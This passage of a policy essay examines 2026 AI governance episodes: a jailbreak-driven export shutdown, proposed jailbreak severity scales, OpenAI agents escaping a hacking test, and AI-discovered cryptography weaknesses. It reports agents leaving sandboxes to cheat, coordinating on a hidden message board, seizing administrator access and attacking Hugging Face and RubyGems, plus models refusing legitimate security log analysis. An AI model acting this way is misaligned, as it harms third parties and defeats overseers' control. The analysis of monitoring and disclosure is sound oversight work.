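These questions came after the shutdown, and secrecy made them harder to ask. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not have to sign off on a letter that created a worldwide licence requirement. Developers had little reason to expect the requirement, because Trump's order of 2 June had explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic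 crackdown* (2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

A government can also make larger mistakes than a company can. The shutdown took the models away from people who were using them to defend networks. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, describes the anger it caused in Europe. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees can lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, the country suffered these harms to stop people from doing something they could do with a cheaper model.

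Many observers also suspected that officials were retaliating over an earlier dispute. Over the winter the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, had demanded that Anthropic drop its last two restrictions on military use, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

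A federal judge found these measures "illegal and baseless" on 27 August. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) holds that the government was retaliating against a critic. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. A few days before calling Anthropic a risk to national security, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. The NSA, which is part of his department, was using Mythos Preview in April despite the ban, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that a narrower case over a different rule was still pending in Washington.

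The ruling concerns different measures, so it does not show that the June order was also retaliation. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute had nothing to do with the export controls. But Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and only Anthropic got a letter, even though Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models. Some of the officials' complaints were about the company's manner. One source told Axios that the solution might come down to a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

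Some evidence suggests that the order was not a punishment. Officials say that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. And the controls lasted 18 days, which would be short for a punishment. Most likely, officials had a real worry and also had very little patience with Anthropic. That impatience is still a problem, because the way a company deals with officials doesn't show how dangerous its model is.

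The August ruling also counts in the state's favour, because a court made the government give its reasons and then struck the measures down. But the ruling took six months, and an AI emergency could be over by then. The state has the stronger claim to decide whether an emergency exists, but in June it was no better able to find out.

### One body to declare and another to act

In June the same small group of officials decided that Fable 5 was a danger and chose what to do about it. Under the Roman arrangement, a technical body would judge how serious a jailbreak is, and officials who answer to voters would choose the response. Amodei had proposed something similar in an essay published two days before the order. As Rozenshtein describes it, the government could block a model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable.

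CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a standing process for testing reported jailbreaks. They would reproduce each attack, try variants of it, run it against other developers' models and rate its severity. Officials had no such testing on 12 June. The process "would not make decisions for the government"; officials would choose a response in proportion to the severity rating. They might ask for a patch, limit access to users who have proved their identity or, in the worst cases, cut off public access. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also argues that the US lacks both a trusted way to evaluate such risks and proportionate remedies.

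To rate severity, the assessors need a scale. CNAS suggests one, and Anthropic has published a draft of another, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They overlap a good deal:

| What the scale measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the unlocked abilities are | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request it works on | Breadth | Universality |
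| Whether it works in long conversations and autonomous tasks | Not scored | Depth |
| How much effort it takes to turn into an attack | Ease of weaponization | Not scored |
| How easily other people can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, the sum of the four scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the result if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

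The draft measures capability gain against the tools attackers already have, and a jailbreak that scores zero on this measure is rated CJS-0, the lowest rating. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 would probably get that rating. The rating may be correct, but it would also be convenient for the company that drafted the scale.

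The rule also gives the same jailbreak a lower rating as widely available models improve, even though an attacker can do just as much harm with it as before. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have rated as severe, but today it would rate zero. Lowering the rating makes sense for deciding whether to recall one product, because a recall achieves little if attackers can use another. But it is less suited to deciding whether there is an emergency, since the emergency may be that everyone now has the ability to do that harm.

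CAISI and the NSA, which CNAS chose as judges, would be weak checks on the departments they belong to. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order, and the NSA is part of the department that was fighting Anthropic in court. Neither could be expected to contradict its own secretary without some protection, such as a legal duty to send its ratings to Congress.

A rating also takes time, and a serious jailbreak could do damage within hours. The law could let officials act first, but have their order lapse unless the technical body confirms the danger within a week or so. Lutnick's letter had no such limit and applied "until further notice".

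## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, July 2026: the company had the evidence and did not know

In June, Anthropic and the government argued over a finding that both had seen. On 21 July, three weeks after that dispute ended, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The attack had ended eight days earlier, but OpenAI had learned only the day before the announcement that its models were responsible.

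The models were taking an internal test of their hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off, when they left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers to try to cheat. The logs that could have revealed this were on OpenAI's own systems.

### Signs in May and June

At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI staff traced the breach back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, includes an earlier entry, for 20 April. That day, an agent (a model working on a task by itself) only saved a file in an unexpected place, and nobody could have been expected to see that as a warning.

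The signs were clearer in late May. By 26 May, agents were getting onto the internet from tests that were supposed to keep them offline. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this and also saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for each other.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test and also found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents took down an internal service by overloading it, and responders investigating the outage found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They revoked the agents' credentials, and on 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents were back on the internet.

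According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, or what it meant that the agents were communicating. Two groups of their colleagues had already come across the board. Over about six weeks, three groups of OpenAI employees each saw part of what was happening, but nobody combined their observations.

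### Who knew what in July

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its servers | Does not notice |
| 16 July | Publishes a notice of the attack, having already told law enforcement; does not know whose agents they were | Does not know that its models were involved |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Still does not know who attacked it | A security alert leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own network |
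| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already cancelled some of the stolen credentials OpenAI is asking about | Realises that the two companies are probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | Praises OpenAI's cooperation | Announces that its models were responsible |

These dates mostly follow OpenAI's technical report, but other accounts differ on several. OpenAI and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, date the break-in to 11–13 July, while Hugging Face's later analysis starts the attack on 9 July. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the agents were active on the internet for more than four days and inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half, which helps explain the gap.

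The date of the call to the FBI is not public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, mentions a report to law enforcement, so the call came on or before that day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, relaying a Reuters investigation, identifies the agency as the FBI. The FBI declined to comment.

Sources give three different dates for the first contact between the companies. OpenAI's report gives 17 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on the Black Hat talk. Four people, including Wolf, told Reuters that the companies first communicated on 20 July. Wolf may not have counted a routine query from a customer.

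Reuters' sources also say that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI dates the alert to 19 July and says that at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Both accounts can be true, because an employee can see that an agent has escaped without knowing where it went.

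The connection emerged on 20 July, almost by accident. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

So Hugging Face also had a clue to the attacker's identity, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it. In its notice of 16 July, Hugging Face guessed that the attacker had used either a jailbroken commercial model or a freely downloadable one, and did not mention the possibility that a developer had lost control of a test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

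OpenAI told Hugging Face what had happened on the same day it understood it, and told the public the next day, while it was seeking government approval to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). It took much longer to explain how long it had not known. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" but did not say when. The public learned of the 27 June alert only from the report of 26 August.

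### Evidence without knowledge

For the purpose of deciding whether there is an emergency, a company knows about a danger only when someone who can stop the model or call an official has understood the evidence. On 12 July OpenAI had the logs, but no such person had understood them.

The problem was that the logs contained far too much for people to read. METR and Redwood Research, which later investigated at OpenAI's request, counted 70,000 messages on the agents' message board, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The logs were not especially hard to interpret. One agent's recorded reasoning about the attack includes the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", which any employee would have understood.

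OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning and flags trouble, but had used it mostly on its employees' coding work and less on research tests. The company now says the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, though that claim is easier to make after studying the attack for a month.

If a White House official had telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 15 July and asked whether an OpenAI model had attacked another company, Altman could have said no and believed it. This episode is therefore a poor example of executives weighing a frightening result and then deciding to keep it from the government. The closest anyone at OpenAI came to deciding whether there was an emergency was on 27 June, when the on-call staff considered whether to stop a test. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked them to think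 about the danger to people outside the company.

The episode therefore strengthens a different worry, that nobody decides whether there is an emergency. A company that is hiding something can change its mind, and an official who suspects it can demand the documents. But if the company doesn't know what its models are doing, officials could question every executive under oath, get truthful answers, and be wrongly reassured.

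OpenAI still had some control over what it was likely to find out, because it chose where to use its monitoring. There is no sign that it limited its monitoring to avoid bad news. Reuters' sources instead explained that OpenAI often runs many tests at once and employees struggle to monitor them all.

OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and the company expects staff to pause the work if they cannshow within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it. The change is a sensible answer to the worry that nobody decides whether to stop, although everyone who gets the page works for OpenAI.

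OpenAI's knowledge also stayed incomplete after weeks of investigation with outside help. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report from September, says that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Bielefeld, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts as early as 13 May and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, though they found no sign that it succeeded or was connected to the July attack. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity went beyond what the report described.

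In another case, agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity.

These discoveries are evidence against a monopoly. The agents left traces on other people's computers, and outsiders found them without access to OpenAI's logs. Tom Hegel of the security firm SentinelOne wants frontier developers to release more data whenever their agents affect someone else's systems. That would let possible victims search their own records instead of waiting for the developer to finish its search.

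### If the harm had stayed inside OpenAI

The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on 19 July the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These actions were not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but they set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover it. So even if the agents had never touched Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably still have discovered the break-in to its own systems on 19 July, but it is much less likely that anyone else would have heard about it.

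The outage of 4 July is the best guide to how OpenAI handles damage it treats as internal. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing within three days. The public learned of the outage a month later, from a talk about the Hugging Face breach.

There is some evidence on the other side. On 20 July, before it had said anything about Hugging Face, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* mentions this disclosure. But that model had also reached a site outside the company, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats harm that nobody else could see.

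California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, because nobody was hurt, so it would hardly have required a report of a smaller incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

OpenAI would probably have patched the flaws and carried on. It might also have kept using that model, which was for internal research and available to few employees. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped all work on the model and put the weights in restricted storage. An official who had never heard of the model could not have asked OpenAI to do this.

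The FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI knew it had caused one. In late August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. They presumably had the power to do this in June too, but they had no reason to.

It also mattered that the victim was an AI company. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly because it uses AI to sort through its security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, which would have taken people days. Anthropic's Fable 5 and an older Opus model had refused the work because the log was full of real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A hospital or a small town's water company might not have noticed the attack at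 all, and then the FBI would have had no evidence to work from either.

### Anthropic and Meta

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. It is unclear whether they would have looked for such cases without OpenAI's example. If they found them by reviewing old logs, then they too had held evidence without knowing what it contained, and one victim's discovery had led three developers to examine what their own models had done.

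They may instead have known already and chosen to keep quiet until OpenAI's announcement made it less embarrassing to admit. The timing fits either explanation.

Perhaps OpenAI would have checked eventually, since models were getting better at hacking and a serious incident somewhere was becoming likely. But an official could not have known when it would check, or whether it would publish what it found. Officials face the same uncertainty about any developer that has announced nothing since July.

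## The encryption warnings of December 2026: two companies and a government decide what the public is told

In July, OpenAI had logs of an attack that nobody there had understood. By autumn, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and this time their researchers understood the danger well. Both companies told the US government. By the time the news came out in December, the companies and officials had already discussed how much to release.

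Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. The two main systems are RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can quickly factor very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which depends on a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but in preparation the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards in the US, has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. Organisations were already moving to them, most of them slowly.

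### From private talks to public warnings

The talks with the government began in the summer, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

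Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. OpenAI paused too. So the government was acting on the danger at least a month before it told the public about it.

The public events took less than a week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move faster to the new standards, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. Many people later confused these discoveries with the lattice attack, which was a separate finding.

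The NSA did not name the companies that had found the weaknesses. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Financial Times named them on Thursday. OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed this on Saturday in a joint statement published on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted closely with the government on "what to disclose and when".

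That phrase suggests a shared decision, though the parties may not have had an equal say. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. The government apparently chose the date of the December warning, whereas Anthropic had chosen when to tell the public about Mythos Preview in April.

### Urgent, but not immediate

Officials and companies described the danger in rather different terms:

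| Speaker and date | Audience | Message |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | Operators and suppliers of national security systems | "Immediately accelerate" the change |
| NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office, 2 December | The public and industry | No "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NIST, 3 December | Organisations in general | Speed up planned changes aggressively |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), 3 December | Journalists | "There is no immediate threat", but existing deadlines are not optional |
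| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | The public | No immediate threat to the public |

The NSA therefore issued both a warning and a reassurance on the same day. KIberblick's *NSA drängt zum Umstieg auf Post-Quanten-Krypto* (2026) quotes the agency's own notice as calling the discoveries, together with the prospect of quantum computers, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the joint statement, which the NSA also published, the three agencies said that recent advances did not present an immediate and widespread threat, an assessment they had reached "in consultation with these technology companies".

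Both messages can be true. Spies can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they learn how, and the NSA says that adversaries are already recording it. Suppose an organisation needs *m* years to change its encryption, its messages must stay secret for *s* years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in *t* years. The last messages sent under the old encryption will be exposed too early if *m* + *s* is greater than *t*. For example, a ministry might need four years to make the change and send cables that must stay secret for ten. Some of those cables will be exposed too early if anyone can break the old encryption within fourteen years, so the ministry should hurry even if nobody can read its cables today.

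The agencies also denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Their statement is consistent with a threat to a few important targets, or with one that reaches everybody in two years. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). This suggests that foreign ministries and exiled dissidents are at greater risk than ordinary people with bank accounts.

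Few readers examined the wording this closely. In Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), *The world is not ending*, even cybersecurity experts struggle to tell how severe the threat is. Rumours were also circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a famous mathematics problem with large implications for encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged along with other cryptocurrencies, and shares in security companies soared. By Saturday a US official was assuring Axios that "people don't need to hoard food". That day the White House amplified the companies' statement and one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who reminded the companies of their commitments under the White House Accord.

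The officials had to sound worried enough that organisations wouldn't put off an expensive upgrade, without sounding so worried that people might panic. So they wrote a separate message for each audience, but everyone could read both.

### What remains secret

As of 7 December, the companies and the government had not disclosed:

- which algorithms are affected
- how the attacks work, how much computing power they need, and whether they require a quantum computer
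- when each company made its discovery
- whether the two companies found the same weakness or different ones

The claim that the companies reported promptly cannot be checked without dates, and the companies say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months". That wording would be accurate whether they called the NSA the next morning or waited until September.

Without the algorithms and methods, nobody can judge how bad the weaknesses are. Cryptographers call a system broken when someone finds an attack faster than its designers allowed for, even if the attack is still far too slow to use. The best general attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2^128 steps. If a model found one that took 2^100 steps, about 270 million times faster, cryptographers would rightly be shocked. But that attack would still take about 10^30 steps, too many for any criminal to carry out. Attacks tend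 to improve once someone has found the first one, though, and researchers expect that here too, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

Outsiders have had to guess, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms the NSA had flagged in its guidance that the secret may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, was "broken" in the cryptographers' sense. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

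### Who can check that there is no immediate threat

Only the companies' own researchers, the NSA and any others they have let in can test this claim. Soghoian understands that the outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret. An expert who broke that promise would risk losing access to the most important event in the field in decades. The public therefore cannot tell whether the experts are silent because they agree with the official account.

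The NSA can at least judge the mathematics for itself. It says it is the largest employer of mathematicians in the US, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. In June, officials had struggled to work out how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. In December, the government relied on the companies to tell it about the encryption weaknesses, but much less to explain them. A company would therefore have had trouble misleading the NSA about how serious its finding was.

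The NSA also has its own reasons for secrecy, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them and can use a weakness that it keeps quiet about. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses, and says that only people with access to classified information could answer. If it did, the companies ended a government monopoly on knowledge of the danger by finding the weaknesses themselves. There is no public evidence that the agency knew, and Whitehouse called the discovery new, although it may only have been new to Britain.

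NIST would be a more natural agency to inform the civilian public, but it has said very little. It named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December, and its one reassurance seems to concern Anthropic's published lattice work rather than the secret discoveries.

The lattice work shows what outside review can add. Before publishing it, Anthropic gave it to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of outside cryptographers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Outside experts found the work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use, and some complained that the announcement was alarmist. NIST remained confident in its standards. Within days, the public could find several second opinions on Anthropic's claim, but the only second opinions on the more serious discoveries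 of the same week came from governments that had agreed to keep the details secret.

Outsiders can infer some of what the insiders believe from how they treat their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Moving that fast is expensive, so they probably believe the danger could become practical within a few years. Britain, however, has kept its timetable, which requires the most important systems to switch by the end of 2030. The British government may know less than the companies, or it may have judged that 2030 was already soon enough.

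If VandeHei's account is right and the companies could break some encryption with enough computing power, whether the threat is immediate depends partly on what they choose to do with their own computers and on whether anyone steals their work.

### Governments outside the circle

Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use. It is unclear whether British mathematicians had checked the result or were passing on an American judgement. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said that those were questions "for NSA", so even a close ally that had been briefed left the answers to the agency. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption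 threat* (2026).

On 3 December, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security urged companies and public bodies to switch quickly to quantum-safe cryptography, as *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) notes that the NSA had already made a similar call. A government can give this advice without a secret briefing, because the post-quantum standards are public and the remedy is much the same whichever of the older algorithms turns out to be weak. Officials in Nairobi or Madrid could repeat the American notice the day after reading it.

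But they could not set priorities. A country can't replace all its encryption at once, and it would help to know whether to begin with websites, software updates or diplomatic traffic. In its guidance, the NSA suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. A foreign government has to take on trust that the stopgap is sound, from an agency whose main job is to read foreign governments' messages.

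Nothing suggests that the NSA is using these weaknesses against anyone. But if it were, governments that have not been given the details would struggle to find out, because they do not know which of their systems to examine. They are worse off than in April, when Anthropic had at least promised to publish the flaws it was withholding and AISI soon published its own test results.

The NSA may further limit who has access to this information. According to Geo News, it has proposed requiring people in the AI industry to hold American security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work. The companies employ experts from around the world, who would need exemptions or have to stop doing this work. One source warned that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it.

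### Is the secrecy justified?

If the companies had published a working attack in October, anyone able to run it could have used it long before most organisations had changed their encryption. Withholding details while defenders prepare is standard practice in computer security, and it would be strange to criticise the two companies for following it. They could also have kept the discovery to themselves, but they reported it, and the public now knows the most useful thing, which is that encryption needs to be changed quickly.

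The comparison with ordinary security practice is limited, though. When a researcher finds a flaw in a program, its maintainer writes a patch, users install it, and the researcher then publishes the details. This usually takes weeks or months. A mathematical weakness in an algorithm can't be patched, so everyone who uses the algorithm must replace it, and the American government has given its own agencies until 2035 to finish. If the details stay secret until everybody is safe, outsiders may wait a decade to review the decision.

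In April Anthropic had at least published hashes of its secret documents and set a deadline for releasing each one. The joint statement of 5 December contains no hashes or deadlines, although the companies could have published hashes with almost no effort.

Secrecy also harms defenders. Soghoian worries about a rushed upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and points out that hurried changes can take down important systems. If engineers knew that only one family of algorithms was affected, they could fix that first and leave the rest for later, but without that information they have to treat everything as urgent or wait to learn more. An adversary's cryptographers can study the NSA's list of unwanted algorithms just as Valsorda did, so capable attackers may be able to work out more of the secret than ordinary administrators can.

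Soghoian proposes that the government brief cryptographers, let them talk, and have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it. The attack could stay secret if a panel of independent experts examined the findings and reported only whether it agreed that nobody can exploit them today. The Cryptography Incident Review Group did something similar with the lattice paper. Any reviewer could leak the details, but a handful of trusted reviewers seems a reasonable risk when billions of people rely on the answer.

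Such a panel would matter because officials and companies decided together, in private, whether this was an emergency or only a reason to upgrade faster. The companies had a stake in the answer, since a declared emergency could have led to strict limits on their models. The officials had one too, if they wanted to avoid a panic or keep a useful weapon. Their conclusion may well be right. According to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), outside experts also urged calm, but they had not seen the findings either.

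Sam Altman of OpenAI told a podcast that the government is right to take charge of deciding "who sees what when". He has a point about code-breaking, because elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how to handle a weapon. VandeHei also approves, although he calls the arrangement "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why it keeps this quiet. Voters cannot hold officials to account for decisions they never hear about, which weakens the main argument for preferring the state's judgement to a company's.

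### How long the secret can last

Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which is the best reason to doubt that anyone will be the only one with this knowledge for long. If they found the same weakness, any developer with a similar model could probably find it too, and if they found different ones, there are probably more to find. The two companies train similar models and may have tested them in similar ways, which makes this evidence a little weaker. Still, it is very unlikely that the two developers that have confirmed such discoveries are the only ones able to make them.

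Some estimates in the Reuters story put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those are right, a Chinese laboratory could by about January reach the position Anthropic was in when it paused in October. The calculation is crude because a lag in general ability doesn't determine when a laboratory will set its models to work on cryptography. The NSA's warning may also have shortened the wait, because people search harder for a result once they know it exists. But even if the true lag is a year, secrecy will end well before most organisations have changed their encryption.

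This makes the pause on research hard to defend as a long-term policy. One of Reuters' sources says Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to it. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also argue that controls on research would harm national security. A short pause is easier to justify because it might give the companies time to secure their models against theft, and the most sensitive networks time to change first.

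The NSA also wants a right to see any significant AI code-breaking results before others do. This would reduce a company's freedom to choose whom to tell and when. But unless the NSA had its own people or monitoring inside the company, it would still depend on the company to recognise the discovery and report it.

Independent discovery also does not guarantee disclosure, because the next discoverer may stay silent. In June, Amazon told the government about a flaw in a competitor's model. But in December, two competitors who knew of a danger agreed with the government to withhold the details, so competition between them did not lead to disclosure. A foreign intelligence service that finds the same weakness next spring will have even less reason to publish it, and the public could still be told that there is no immediate threat after that has stopped being true.

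## California's incident reporting law and the limits of a duty to report

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption weaknesses they had found, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview in April. The next company with bad news may prefer to keep it quiet, and the obvious remedy is a law requiring it to report. California passed the first such law in the US, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months later, the law did not require OpenAI to report anything, at least in the state's view.

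### What a developer must report

The Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Some of its duties and all of its fines apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year. A start-up that has trained such a model but has little revenue must therefore report incidents, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

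What they must report is a "critical safety incident", which is any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

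A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

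The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be a few lines long, but it must give the incident's date, a plain description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

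These deadlines apply only to incidents. A test result showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen is not an incident, so neither deadline applies. Large developers must disclose such results in other ways. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

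Three months between summaries is a long time in this industry. If Anthropic had sent one the day before its staff began using Mythos Preview in February, the next would have been due in late May, more than six weeks after it announced the model publicly. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* places the reporting portal with the state's cybersecurity centre. That centre's April bulletin on Mythos relied on Anthropic's public statements, so either the centre had nothing better from the company or the bulletin's writers could not use what it had. Under the Act, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use.

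The public will see very little of what companies report, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services (OES) may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 it will publish an anonymous annual summary, so readers won't learn which models caused the incidents, as the California news site CalMatters points out. The case for secrecy is reasonable, because a company will probably write a franker report if its rivals and potential attackers can't read it.

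The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The smallest company that could face the fine takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. A company that hid a serious incident would have more to fear from other lawsuits and angry officials than from the Act.

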